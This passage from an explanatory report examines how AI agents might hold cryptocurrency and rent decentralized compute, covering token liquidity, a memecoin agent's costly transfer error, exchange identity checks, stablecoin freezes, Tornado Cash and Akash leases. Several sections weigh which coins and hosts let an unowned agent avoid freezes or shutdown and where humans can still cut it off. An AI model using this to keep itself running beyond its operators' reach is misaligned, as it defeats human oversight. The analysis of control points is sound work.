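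The listed value of coins can lead to real expenses even if nobody can sell them at that price. Vasileva writes that Ayrey's lawyers looked for a way to assign the coins to Truth Terminal without leaving him with an outsized tax bill based on their paper value. A tax authority that used the latest price could have charged him more than the coins would have sold for.

### What a stranger got for 52 million LOBSTAR

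In February 2026, Lobstar Wilde overpaid a stranger by sending him its entire holding of its own memecoin, which he sold almost immediately. Both the listed value and the sale proceeds are known, which is rare for an agent's tokens.

Nik Pash, an OpenAI engineer who writes online as pashpashpash, built the agent with a toolkit called OpenClaw. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he gave it $50,000 in SOL and an account on X, and told it to become a millionaire. Strangers then created a memecoin named LOBSTAR, sent the agent 5% of the supply and arranged for it to receive trading fees from the coin. The agent began regularly sending small amounts of LOBSTAR, with a mocking comment, to people who begged for money on X.

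One of them, who called himself "treasure David", asked for 4 SOL, or about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent intended to send him roughly that much in LOBSTAR. It sent 52,439,283 tokens instead, according to ChainCatcher.

Pash explains the mistake in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's previous session had crashed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit, so he started a new one and told the agent to read its old conversations. It learned from them that it gave tokens to beggars, but not that it already owned 52 million. After buying about $300 worth for David, it checked its balance, assumed that all the tokens came from this purchase, and sent them.

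Pash's explanation is more convincing than the decimal error that some people on X suspected. They suspected it because 4 SOL would have bought about 52,439 tokens, almost exactly a thousandth of the number sent. But the agent sent the wallet's whole balance, and a thousandfold error would have matched that only by coincidence.

Published values for the gift range from $250,000 to $450,000, mainly because LOBSTAR's price rose as the story spread. ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* gives about $250,000 at the time of the transfer and $442,000 at a later peak. SolanaFloor gives $441,000 for the time of the transfer, but the agent's post from soon afterwards, quoted by ForkLog, mentions "a quarter million dollars", which supports the lower figure.

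David sold all the tokens within about 15 minutes and received around $40,000. This was 16% of the lower value and 9% of the higher one. The constant-product formula gives a rough estimate of how much money was available to him. If he received R for tokens with a listed value of V, the pool had

y = VR/(V − R)

dollars before the sale. This gives about $48,000 for the lower value and $44,000 for the higher one. The estimate treats his trades as one sale into a single pool, but it suggests that he took most of the money there was.

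He might have got much more by waiting. LOBSTAR's trading volume reached about $42 million within 24 hours, and SolanaFloor later put the value of the same tokens at almost $550,000. But a pool with high trading volume can still hold little money, because the same dollars can go in and out many times. If he had waited, he would have depended on the new buyers who came for the joke, and they might have left if they saw him selling.

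The $450,000 in Pash's title is therefore a poor measure of what the agent lost. It had received nearly all the tokens free, and could probably have sold them for no more than about $48,000 that morning. The attention also brought in more trading fees. Pash says the agent's wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the weekend, six times what he had put in. *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story* (Godbole, 2026) reports that some people on X suspected a publicity stunt. The fees would have been a motive, but they don't show that anyone planned the transfer.

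Marino and Juels mention the incident as an example of harm from agents with cryptocurrency, but get some details wrong. They write that the agent meant to send $100 worth of SOL and that its mistake raised the price of SOL by 32%. According to Pash, the agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR to send, and Godbole's CoinDesk report says that the price of LOBSTAR rose by 32%. A gift of this size could not plausibly have had such an effect on SOL, one of the largest cryptocurrencies. Their error matters because a 32% rise in SOL would mean that one agent's mistake had moved a major market, whereas memecoins often move that much in a day.

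### Bitcoin and stablecoins

Slippage hardly affects a wallet that holds bitcoin, unless it sells an enormous amount. Traders buy and sell billions of dollars' worth of bitcoin on a typical day, across many competing exchanges. If buyers had $100 million available near the current price, the constant-product formula would give a loss of about $25 on a sale of $50,000. Bitcoin is still a risky way to store an agent's budget, because its price can fall before the agent needs the money.

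Large stablecoins avoid most of that risk too. Their issuers promise to exchange each coin for a dollar, so traders who can make that exchange have a reason to buy whenever the price drops below a dollar. An agent may not need to sell its stablecoins if its suppliers accept them. The coins' listed value is therefore close to what the agent can spend, as long as the issuer stays solvent and doesn't freeze them.

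Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal $50,000 in bitcoin. This was a tiny fraction of the wallet's later listed value, but Ayrey could have sold the bitcoin for almost the full $50,000 on the day it arrived.

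## Exchange identity checks, cash conversion and frozen coins

Suppose an agent has 10,000 USDC in a self-custodial wallet and owes money to a supplier that accepts only bank transfers. It can sell the coins for almost $10,000, but to pay the supplier, the agent has to send them to an off-ramp, usually an exchange, which sells them and transfers the dollars to a bank account. Exchanges and banks have to know who their customers are, and an agent is neither a person nor a company.

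### From the wallet to the bank

For most of the route coins take, nobody is required to check who owns them. Companies that write self-custodial wallet software generally don't have to if they cannot access the keys. Validators don't have to either.

In the United States, regulation depends mainly on which of three roles someone has under guidance by FinCEN (2013), the Treasury bureau that enforces rules against money laundering. A user obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services, an exchanger swaps it for other money as a business, and an administrator issues a currency and can redeem it. Exchangers and administrators are generally money transmitters, which must register, keep records and report to the government, but users have none of these duties.

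Under the same guidance, someone who created coins by mining and spent them on goods was a user, while a miner who sold them for dollars was a money transmitter. In a 2014 ruling, FinCEN relaxed its position on sales for miners who sell only on their own account. Allen and colleagues cite the distinction between users and money transmitters as a sign that US regulation has gradually adapted to permissionless money.

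An agent that buys computing power with its own coins acts like a "user" under FinCEN's guidance. It doesn't quite fit the definition, because a user is a "person" and software is not a legal person, but the guidance doesn't require anyone to register because of such purchases. An agent that swapped coins on behalf of strangers would be acting like an exchanger, and whoever ran it would probably have to register.

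Identity-check and reporting duties begin when the coins reach the exchange. The exchange typically asks a new customer for a name, date of birth, address and identity document, and checks that they match. It then watches the account for suspicious activity and reports any to the authorities. The bank that receives the dollars has already made similar checks on the account holder.

| Party | Must it establish who the customer is? | What it can do |
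|---|---|---|
| Maker of self-custodial wallet software | Generally not | Very little once the user has the software and the key |
| Validator | No | Leave the payment out of a block, though another validator may include it |
| Stablecoin issuer | For customers who buy or redeem coins directly | Freeze its own coins at any address |
| Exchange | Yes | Refuse the customer, hold the deposit, report it |
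| Bank | Yes | Refuse or freeze the transfer and sometimes reverse it |

If the supplier accepted USDC, the payment would involve only the first three parties.

The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will tighten checks at exchanges from 10 July 2027. It bans crypto firms from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts that use coins designed to hide transactions. It also requires full identity checks on one-off transactions of €1,000 or more, even if the customer has no account. Makers of self-custodial wallets do not count as crypto firms under the regulation if they have no control over the coins, so an agent could still create a wallet without identifying anyone.

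### What software cannot show an exchange

A firm uses an identity check to establish which person or organisation is responsible for an account. The authorities can then tax, sue or prosecute that person or organisation, and the firm can check the name against sanctions lists. An AI agent has no date of birth, nationality or company number because no legal system registers software as a person. It also cannot be a party to the exchange's customer contract. A more capable model would have the same problem because the obstacle is legal status.

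A company can open an account in its own name and own the coins, but the exchange also has to identify the people behind the company. In the United States and the EU, these generally include anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and someone who manages or controls it. These people can close the account or tell the company to stop paying for the agent. If the agent's operator disappears, any other directors of the company take over this power.

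In a trust, a trustee owns property and manages it for beneficiaries or for a permitted purpose. The trustee would be the exchange's customer, and the exchange would also ask who set up the trust and who benefits from it. A trustee must follow the trust's terms, so the trustee might keep paying an AI agent's bills after the agent's creator died. Truth Terminal's planned foundation would give human custodians a similar role.

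A human nominee who opens an account in their own name is its legal holder. The exchange must ask whether the nominee is acting for somebody else, but a nominee acting for an AI agent has no other legal person to name. The agent could not sue the nominee for keeping the money.

All three arrangements give the agent access to a bank by giving a person power over its money. Wu observes that regulators can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys, but that responsibility is unresolved when an anonymous developer deploys one on decentralized infrastructure. An exchange avoids this problem by requiring a customer's name before opening an account.

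### Names that travel with the money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. Under its "travel rule", a firm that sends a customer's coins to another firm must also send details of the sender and the recipient. If Alice sends coins to Bob, her exchange gives his exchange both customers' names and account details, and each exchange keeps a record. FATF lets countries apply lighter requirements below 1,000 dollars or euros. The US threshold is $3,000, while the EU applies the rule to transfers of any size.

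When coins arrive from a self-custodial wallet, no sending firm can supply the details, so the receiving exchange has to ask its own customer where the coins came from. For transfers above €1,000, EU rules in force since the end of 2024 also require the exchange to assess whether the customer controls the wallet.

The rule works only if firms in both countries follow it. In its July survey, FATF (2026) found that 91 of 109 jurisdictions had passed a law to implement the rule, up from 85 of 117 the year before. But 55 of these 91 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action focused on it. The 91 are also only 44% of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network. Of the rest, 58 did not answer the survey and others did not receive this question, some of them because they ban crypto firms.

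FATF did not verify the survey answers, and its formal assessments are less favourable. It rates one of 149 jurisdictions as fully compliant with its cryptocurrency standards, 51 as largely compliant, 64 as partially compliant and 33 as non-compliant. Enforcement varies between firms and countries.

### Sanctions lists and tracing

Exchanges also screen for sanctions. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and organisations that Americans may not deal with, and some entries include cryptocurrency addresses. An exchange checks the list for its customers' names and for the addresses that send them coins. Address screening can identify an agent that has no name if someone has listed its address.

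Listed owners can create new addresses, so exchanges also use tracing to find coins that came from listed addresses. Analysts start with addresses whose owners they know and follow payments on the public ledger. They also group addresses that probably have the same owner. For example, one Bitcoin payment can combine coins from several addresses. Each address requires its own signature, so the same person probably has all the keys, though this inference can be wrong.

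Courts have accepted forensic evidence about who ran an anonymous service. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, a US appeals court found the evidence linking Roman Sterlingov to Bitcoin Fog reliable enough and upheld his conviction. Bitcoin Fog was a mixer, a service that pools customers' coins to make them harder to trace.

Investigators who traced an agent's wallet could see who first funded it and whom it paid. An exchange's records might then name the operator, but tracing a payment to a server's owner might be more useful, because the owner could turn off the machine.

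These methods faced a much bigger test on 29 October 2026, when attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026), two tracing companies attributed the theft to North Korean hackers within a day, and the FBI confirmed this on 31 October. The FBI also published 628 addresses (608 on Ethereum, 19 on Bitcoin and one on Solana) and urged exchanges, node operators and other firms to block transactions linked to them.

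Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea’s Binance Hack* reports that within a week the tracing company Elliptic had counted more than 20,000 wallets and at least 65,000 transactions in the laundering operation. The FBI's list had about 3% as many addresses, so a firm that checked only for exact matches would have missed most of the wallets. The analysts could still see where the coins were, but they needed somebody with the power to stop the coins from moving.

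### How an issuer freezes an address

A stablecoin's issuer often has that power. USDC and USDT, the largest stablecoin, both have a blocklist in their smart contracts, which the issuer can change. A freeze usually goes as follows:

1. Police, a court, a sanctions authority or the issuer's own staff identify an address.
2. The issuer reviews the case and decides whether to act.
3. Staff with the contract's administrative keys sign a transaction that adds the address to the blocklist.
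4. A validator puts the transaction in a block. From then on, the contract rejects any transfer of the coin out of that address. Circle's contract for USDC also rejects transfers into it.
5. The issuer may later remove the address from the list. Tether, which issues USDT, can also destroy the frozen coins and issue replacements to the victims or the authorities.

The agent would still have its private key and see its balance, but the coin's contract would no longer accept its payments. Sealing the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE) would make no difference, because the issuer doesn't need the key to freeze the address. The freeze affects only the issuer's own coin, so the agent could still spend any ether at the same address. If the coin exists on several blockchains, the issuer has to block the address on each one.

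Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). It has returned about 1.2 billion to owners and law enforcement by issuing new coins. After the Binance theft, Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion, more than a fifth of all it has frozen, and Circle froze more than $800 million, as The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026) reports. Tether says it acted within 30 minutes.

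Issuers sometimes freeze coins before a public sanctions listing. In April 2026 Tether froze $344 million at two addresses based on information from OFAC and the police. The next day, OFAC identified the addresses as belonging to Iran's central bank.

Only 3.6% of the addresses Tether has blocked have ever been unblocked, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide from the law firm EMM Legal. The guide also reports that over 12 months Tether blocked 4,858 addresses holding $2.24 billion. Most of the freezes still in place may be justified, since the frozen coins are mainly connected with fraud and theft. If Tether froze an AI agent's coins by mistake, the agent would be worse off than a human holder because it could not hire a lawyer or bring a claim in its own name.

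The US GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025 and takes effect no later than 18 January 2027, requires issuers of stablecoins meant for payments to be able to freeze their coins. Issuers also need a licence and must back every coin with a dollar's worth of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets, and publish the contents of this reserve every month. The Act treats them as financial institutions under the main US law against money laundering, so they have to monitor transactions, report suspicious ones and comply with sanctions.

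Stablecoin issuers must be technically able to block, freeze and reject prohibited transactions, and must obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy coins. US platforms may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin unless that issuer can and will obey such orders too. This affects Tether, which is based in El Salvador.

The Act requires issuers to identify their own account holders. An agent that receives USDC from a customer and spends it would not normally have an account with Circle, so Circle might know only its address and payments. Circle could still freeze the coins, but only after someone gave it a reason to.

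### Coins without an issuer

Nobody can freeze bitcoin in a self-custodial wallet this way, because it has no issuer and no contract with a blocklist. The same is true of ether on the main Ethereum network. The Binance theft shows the difference, because the attackers took both coins that can be frozen and coins that can't.

The tracing company TRM Labs put the theft at $6.36 billion. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that TRM Labs counted about $2.67 billion in stablecoins that four issuers had frozen, or 42% of the total. TRM Labs estimated that the attackers still had more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion.

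Whether anyone can freeze a coin depends on the network as well as the coin. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council that used its emergency powers to freeze 8,426 ether there. This ether was worth about $18 million at the price on the day after the theft, less than 1% of what issuers had frozen in stablecoins.

When a coin has no issuer that can freeze it, the authorities have to persuade each possible recipient to refuse it. The FBI's list, for example, works only at firms that use it. An issuer's freeze stops every transfer at once, even to someone who hasn't heard of the theft. Bitcoin is therefore safer from a freeze than USDC for an agent, despite the price risk, but the agent would have to find suppliers who accept bitcoin or exchange some of it whenever it paid a bill.

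A freeze also doesn't decide who owns the coins. According to Mint, the US Justice Department obtained court authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the frozen money and was still pursuing the rest. Courts can order a coin's issuer to act, but Bitcoin has no issuer, so to move bitcoin they would need the key or a person who has it.

### Tornado Cash

The US government has also tried to stop Tornado Cash, a mixer that existed mainly as smart contracts on Ethereum. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change the core contracts, so nobody, including the developers, could turn those contracts off.

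OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, saying that North Korean hackers and other criminals had used it to launder money. The listing included the addresses of its smart contracts. Americans could no longer use them legally, but the contracts kept running for anyone who called them.

Six users sued, with funding from Coinbase, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled that OFAC had exceeded its powers. The law OFAC relied on lets it block the "property" of foreign people and organisations. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that nobody could own the unchangeable contracts because nobody could control them or keep others from using them. The court acknowledged the harm from money laundering but left any change in the law to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

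The ruling covered only contracts that nobody could alter, and it binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It had no effect on the criminal case against Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers.

In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that prosecutors accused him of knowingly helping criminals conceal more than $1 billion. Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on both undecided charges, while Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, arguing that the evidence was insufficient.

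Storm argues that he wrote open-source code and did not control how people used it. CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm* quotes him describing Tornado Cash as "a protocol I don't control". This is true of the core contracts, but his conviction suggests that giving up control of the code does not necessarily protect the people who built a business around it. He faces up to five years in prison on that conviction, and up to 40 more if a jury convicts him on the other charges.

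FATF's standards similarly cover a financial service built from smart contracts if somebody controls it, even when that person is hard to identify, but exclude a truly decentralized one. In practice, regulators rarely find the controllers. Of 142 jurisdictions that answered, 132 had not identified any such service that fell under the standards in their territory, and only two had licensed or registered one.

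An AI agent would be easier to stop than Tornado Cash's contracts. Thousands of nodes keep copies of those contracts, while an agent's model has to run on particular machines. Somebody owns those machines, so the Fifth Circuit's argument about ownership would not protect them. In the announcement that covered the $1.2 billion, the Justice Department also said it had seized cloud infrastructure that supported a separate North Korean hacking operation. Investigators may struggle to find the right machine, but they would not need a new legal theory to seize it.

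### When the suppliers accept coins

All the identity checks described so far apply to customers of exchanges and banks. They are a serious obstacle for a holder who needs ordinary money to pay wages, rent or taxes, but one whose suppliers accept coins directly may never use either.

Marino and Juels point out that the growing use of stablecoins may reduce the need to cash out through exchanges. They also describe x402, an open standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. An agent that earns USDC from one website and spends it at another does not need a bank account for either payment.

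No one knows how much money moves directly between self-custodial wallets. FATF calls these payments a structural gap in the rules because they involve no intermediary with a duty to report them. Of 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk, 58 considered it high, but only 31 of 133 collected data on the size of the market. FATF could not give a reliable total because the tracing companies' figures differed too much.

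The share of an agent's budget that avoids the off-ramp can also be misleading, because one indispensable supplier that accepts only bank money can make the off-ramp as important as if every supplier did. Suppose an agent earns 5,000 USDC a month, spends 4,000 on rented processors from owners who accept USDC, and needs $1,000 for a model from a company that accepts only bank cards. It can pay 80% of its bills without anyone passing an identity check, but it stops working if it can't pay for the model. Some sellers of computing power also check their customers' identities, whatever the form of payment.

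Exchange controls can affect an AI agent that never uses an exchange. Suppliers who accept its coins usually have electricity bills and rent to pay, so they may go to an exchange to convert the coins to cash. The exchange identifies the supplier and traces the deposit back to the agent's address. If that address is on a sanctions list or has received stolen coins, the exchange may freeze the supplier's money, which gives the supplier a good reason to refuse the agent next time.

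But this pressure depends on the coins having a suspicious history. If the agent earned them through honest work and has no sanctioned customers, the exchange has little reason to object, and the supplier receives its dollars. Tracing the coins would not show that nobody controls the agent, and no sanctions list exists for software that no longer has an operator.

An operator who wanted to cut off such an agent's money could ask Circle, the issuer of USDC, to freeze the agent's coins. The operator would have to know the wallet's address and explain why Circle should act, and Circle might want a court order, since the coins could belong to somebody else. Bitcoin has no issuer, so the operator couldn't make this request if the agent kept its savings in bitcoin.

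## How decentralized compute markets work

An AI agent that can spend cryptocurrency still needs a machine to run on. In a decentralized compute market, the customer, or tenant, chooses among bids from many separate machine owners. The documentation for Akash, a network whose token dates from 2020, describes its market in enough detail to follow one rental from start to finish.

### One rental, from request to refund

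Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes how a rental proceeds once the tenant has prepared its request:

1. The tenant posts a request on Akash's blockchain, listing the processors and memory it needs and the most it will pay. It also puts a deposit in escrow, an account that pays out only under the network's rules.
2. The request stays open for about five minutes. Owners' software submits bids automatically, most of them within two minutes.
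3. The tenant accepts a bid, and the blockchain records a lease that fixes the price.
4. The tenant sends its full instructions directly to the owner's machine, which downloads the software and starts it, typically within a minute.
5. The owner earns rent from the escrow with every new block, about every six seconds.
6. The lease ends when the tenant closes it, the owner closes it or the deposit runs out.

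Owners also put down a deposit, which they get back when the bid closes. Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* explains that free bids would harm performance and security, presumably because anyone could flood the market with them.

Akash tenants pay in ACT, a credit worth about a dollar, which they can get with a bank card or with Akash's token, AKT. In one of Akash's examples, a bid of 0.01 ACT per block comes to 6 ACT an hour, or 144 a day. The software stops as soon as the tenant's deposit runs out. Akash sends no warning, so an agent would have to track its own balance.

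### Checking the hardware and the work

Escrow protects the owner from a tenant who can't pay, and the tenant from an owner who takes the money and disappears. It does not show that the owner supplied the promised processor. On Akash, rent builds up with each block whether the job runs well or badly. A tenant who notices a problem can close the lease and lose only the rent charged so far.

The simplest way for an owner to cheat is to advertise a better machine than the tenant gets. An owner can also sell the same processor to several tenants at once. If a network rewards people for making machines available, they have a reason to register machines that don't exist. Wu reports that fake devices flooded io.net, another compute network, in 2024. Allen and colleagues warn that if a network paid extra for well-connected machines, an owner could divide one machine into several small ones and collect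 the premium for each. A tenant who rented all the pieces would get worse performance than from the undivided machine.

Akash's existing safeguard is an audit in which reviewers check an owner's description of the hardware and run a long benchmark before approving it, according to Akash Network's *Provider Audit*. Tenants can restrict their requests to audited owners. But Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* says owners lock up AKT only while they have active bids and leases, so a dishonest owner has no permanent deposit to lose.

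AEP-86, a proposal from Akash Network, would replace this audit with five levels of verification. It assumes that any report from an owner's machine could be false, because the owner controls the machine. The lowest level confirms only that the owner has registered and that the machine responds. The next level requires approved software and an identifiable operator. Higher up, an auditor rents the machine, measures its performance and checks its location, and the owner posts a bond that the network can confiscate for misrepresentation. Later tests run while other tenants are using the machine, to detect overselling. The highest level adds an inspection of the data centre.

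Auditors would post bonds as well. If two of them disagreed about an owner by more than one level, the network would void their findings and freeze their bonds. The proposal treats benchmarks as the final defence, since an owner who claims to have eight powerful GPUs must deliver the performance of eight. A benchmark is convincing only for the period of the test, and an owner could change the setup afterwards, so the proposal also calls for repeated checks.

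A benchmark also doesn't prove that a particular job ran correctly. If an owner sells answers from a large model, the tenant may not notice if some come from a smaller, cheaper one. The tenant could repeat part of the work elsewhere and compare the results, or ask for an attestation from a trusted execution environment (TEE). Allen and colleagues also describe cryptographic proofs that a computation was correct. Checking such a proof usually takes much less work than repeating the computation, but producing one for a large model takes a lot of computation.

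Tenants also risk the owner reading their data. In a July 2026 announcement copied on Simplify's *Akash Network* page, Akash introduced confidential computing and conceded that tenants had previously relied on owners' reputations and on audits to protect their data. For an agent, that data could include the private key to its wallet.

A valid proof that machines did some work doesn't mean that anyone needed it. Pearl, a blockchain project, pays miners for GPU calculations that it markets as useful. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) found that Pearl's miners were using 112 megawatts while contracts for customers' jobs were still planned. Together AI, a company that sells access to AI models, offered a discounted service connected with Pearl, but it ran the model on its own GPUs and used mining income to lower the price.

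### How large the networks are

The networks sell different things. Akash rents out general-purpose servers, which have historically come from data-centre operators. In 2026 it began a trial that lets people rent out their home GPUs. *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (2026) describes io.net, Aethir and Render as pools of underused GPUs from sources such as gaming computers and data centres. Bittensor is a family of separate markets that share one token, TAO. Theta rents out GPUs and rewards their owners based on how quickly they complete a task. Livepeer processes video and runs AI on it.

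The most useful figures for Akash come from a report by the research company Messari, summarised in TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*. Livepeer's *Real-time AI Video Drives Q1 ATHs* (2026) also cites Messari.

| Network | Published figures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Akash | 334 GPUs, 84 of them in use; $253,250 in lease revenue in the first quarter of 2026 | Messari, through TokenPost |
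| io.net | 327,000 registered devices; 2,000 to 7,000 active on a typical day | Wu |
| Bittensor | $43 million in revenue across all its markets in the first quarter of 2026 | Wu |
| Livepeer | $257,300 in customer fees in the first quarter of 2026 | Messari, through Livepeer |
| Theta | Savings of 50–70% | Theta's advertising, quoted by Allen and colleagues |

Akash's figures imply that 25% of its GPUs were in use, although TokenPost gives 33.7%. Akash Network has claimed more than 1,000 GPUs and average use of 60% in a review that includes figures from February 2025. Some of the difference may be a real decline, since TokenPost reports that GPU capacity fell by 57.5% in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Wu puts lease revenue at about $1 million in the first quarter of 2025, so it fell by about three-quarters in a year.

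Most Akash rentals seem to be small and short. An average of 583 leases were active at any time in the first quarter of 2026, at about $145 a month each. Tenants opened 43,540 leases in those 90 days, or about 484 a day, so the average lease lasted about 1.2 days (583 / 484). Tests and failed attempts probably lower this average, and some tenants may stay for months. In March, Akash introduced a one-click service for launching AI agents, and daily lease numbers then grew faster.

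*Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026) puts total spending on Akash since its launch at $5 million. CoreWeave, a conventional GPU rental company, took in $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026). At that rate, CoreWeave takes in $5 million in a little over four hours.

Registered capacity is a poor measure, as the io.net figures show. At most about 2% of the registered devices are active on a typical day, and the registered total includes old registrations and fake devices from 2024. Wu accepts that any market has more supply than customers need at a given moment, but considers this gap too wide to ignore. He adds that no independent body monitors the difference between claimed and actual capacity.

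Revenue can mislead too, because customers may pay only a small part of what owners receive. Chutes, Bittensor's leading market, pays out 20 to 40 times as much in new tokens as it earns from customers. In December 2025 Bittensor halved the number of TAO it issues, from 7,200 to 3,600 a day, which reduces the subsidy unless the token's price rises. Wu compares such subsidies to the early losses of large cloud companies, which kept prices low until they had enough customers. If demand doesn't grow in the same way, owners may leave or raise their prices.

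### What a cheaper GPU is worth

Theta advertised savings of 50–70% in late 2025, and Akash claimed 70–85% compared with Amazon's SageMaker cloud service. SageMaker also manages the software for running models, so part of the price difference may pay for help that Akash tenants don't get.

Allen and colleagues object to comparing machines by price per GPU-hour, because tenants need to know how much generated text or training they get per dollar. For example, suppose a conventional machine costs $3 an hour and produces 3 million words, or $1 per million. A machine on a decentralized market costs 70% less, or 90 cents an hour. If slow connections between its GPUs cut its output to 600,000 words an hour, each million words costs $1.50. In general, a machine discounted by a fraction s saves money only if it does more than 1 − s times as much work per hour as the conventional one, or more than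 30% as much at a 70% discount.

A model that fits on one GPU avoids most of these delays, so more of the advertised saving may be real. Jobs that split a model across distant machines can lose the entire saving. Allen and colleagues call for independent measurements of the networks' performance and more rigorous cost comparisons between decentralized AI projects and centralized services. Without these, the advertised percentages describe only rental prices, not the cost of finished work.

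Prices also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that rental prices for Nvidia's H100 rose by 40%. On the GPU rental site vast.ai, prices for budget GPUs were stable for six months, then rose by 90% within two weeks in May 2026, while the share of GPUs in use rose from 57% to 94%. An agent with a fixed income could lose almost half its computing power in such a rise. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* links the rise to the release of new mining software for Pearl but doesn't rule out other causes. In November, Overclock Labs' *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026) announced contracts that would let customers secure GPU capacity in advance.

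### Who can switch off a tenant

Akash's blockchain can keep running if any one machine owner leaves, so no single owner can stop the network. But each job runs on a particular owner's machine, and that owner can stop the job without anyone else's agreement.

Akash Network's *Lease Management* explains how owners can close a lease. They select a reason, such as an unstable job, planned removal of the machine, or "unspecified". Tenants have been able to see the reason since June 2026, under a change described in Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024). Some leases require a notice period, and the blockchain rejects attempts to close them early. The owner could still unplug the machine, since the blockchain controls the lease and the payments but not the machine's power supply.

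Owners can also block particular software, according to Akash Network's *Operations*. An owner who found an unwanted agent could refuse to run that program again, but other owners would have to block it on their own machines.

A tenant who loses a machine can ask other owners for bids, but an agent whose only copy was on that machine is no longer running and cannot sign a new request. Its deposit may also be stuck. Akash Network's *Provider FAQ and Guide* says the money stays in escrow until the tenant closes the order, although *Deployments & Lifecycle* says Akash returns it.

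#### The data centre

Many machine owners depend on somebody else's building, power and internet connection, and conventional hosts can set rules for their customers. Akamai's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 1 August, forbids unlawful use and covers anyone to whom the customer gives access "directly or indirectly". If an owner rented servers from Akamai and sublet them to an agent, the agent's conduct could put the owner in breach. Akamai could then act against the owner, even without knowing who or what the tenant was.

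A failure at a host can stop jobs even when no one decides to remove them. The Amazon outage of October 2025 disrupted several cryptocurrency platforms in this way. An agent running on one rented machine faces the same risk if that machine depends on the affected data centre.

#### The company behind the market

Overclock Labs, a San Francisco company, leads Akash's development and holds its domains and trademarks, according to Blockworks' *Akash Network Token Transparency Filing*. Two Overclock executives are among the five directors of the Cayman Islands foundation that funds some of the network's operations.

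According to Akash Network's *Architectural Overview*, a payment gateway opens the escrow for tenants who pay by card. The gateway's operator or the card company can refuse a payment. The terms for Akash Network's home-computer service also require users to follow the company's rules to have access, even though independent owners may process the requests. But the market's orders and leases are on a blockchain, so closing a website or a card account would not by itself end a lease that already has money in escrow.

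The payment system has a "circuit breaker" that can pause the creation of new ACT. During a pause, tenants can top up their deposits with AKT instead, which is meant to keep existing jobs running.

#### The token holders

Holders of AKT vote on upgrades and economic rules. In November, Akash Network's *Akash Announces Migration to Solana* (2026) reported that 97% had voted to move the market to the Solana blockchain over the next 24 months. If they can replace the entire blockchain, they could presumably also adopt stricter rules for tenants, or an upgrade that rejects payments from a particular address.

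Governance votes would probably be too slow to deal with an emergency, whereas an owner could close a lease the same day. Voting on the payment reform that introduced ACT ran from 6 to 13 March 2026, and the change took effect on 23 March.

#### Courts and identity checks

A court can act without controlling the network if it can give an order to someone who controls the machine. The lease can help identify that person, because it is on a public ledger and lists the blockchain addresses of both the tenant and the owner. An investigator who knows an agent's address may therefore be able to find out who is hosting it. AEP-86 would make this easier by recording the identity of owners above the lowest level. Enforcement would still be difficult if the owner were unverified or in a country that did not cooperate.

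An order against Overclock Labs could cover its website and payment services, while an order against the machine's owner could stop the job. If the agent had copies on several owners' machines, the authorities would have to compel or persuade every owner to stop them.

Identity checks on tenants would give investigators another lead. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American companies renting out computing infrastructure verify the identities of their foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers do the same. On a decentralized market, regulators would have to decide whether this duty fell on each machine owner, the company behind the website or both. An agent could not pass the check in its own name, just as it cannot open an exchange account. A person or company would have to rent the machine for it, and the authorities could then order that tenant to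 close the lease.

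## Which AI models can run or be trained on scattered hardware

An agent that has rented a machine still needs a model that fits on it. Running an existing model takes between one GPU and a few dozen, so a single owner may be able to supply them all. Training a large model from scratch can take tens of thousands of GPUs that exchange data constantly. Scattered hardware is therefore much better suited to running models than to training them, although several groups have trained fairly large models over the internet since 2024.

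### Running a model

The memory a model needs is roughly

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight + working memory.

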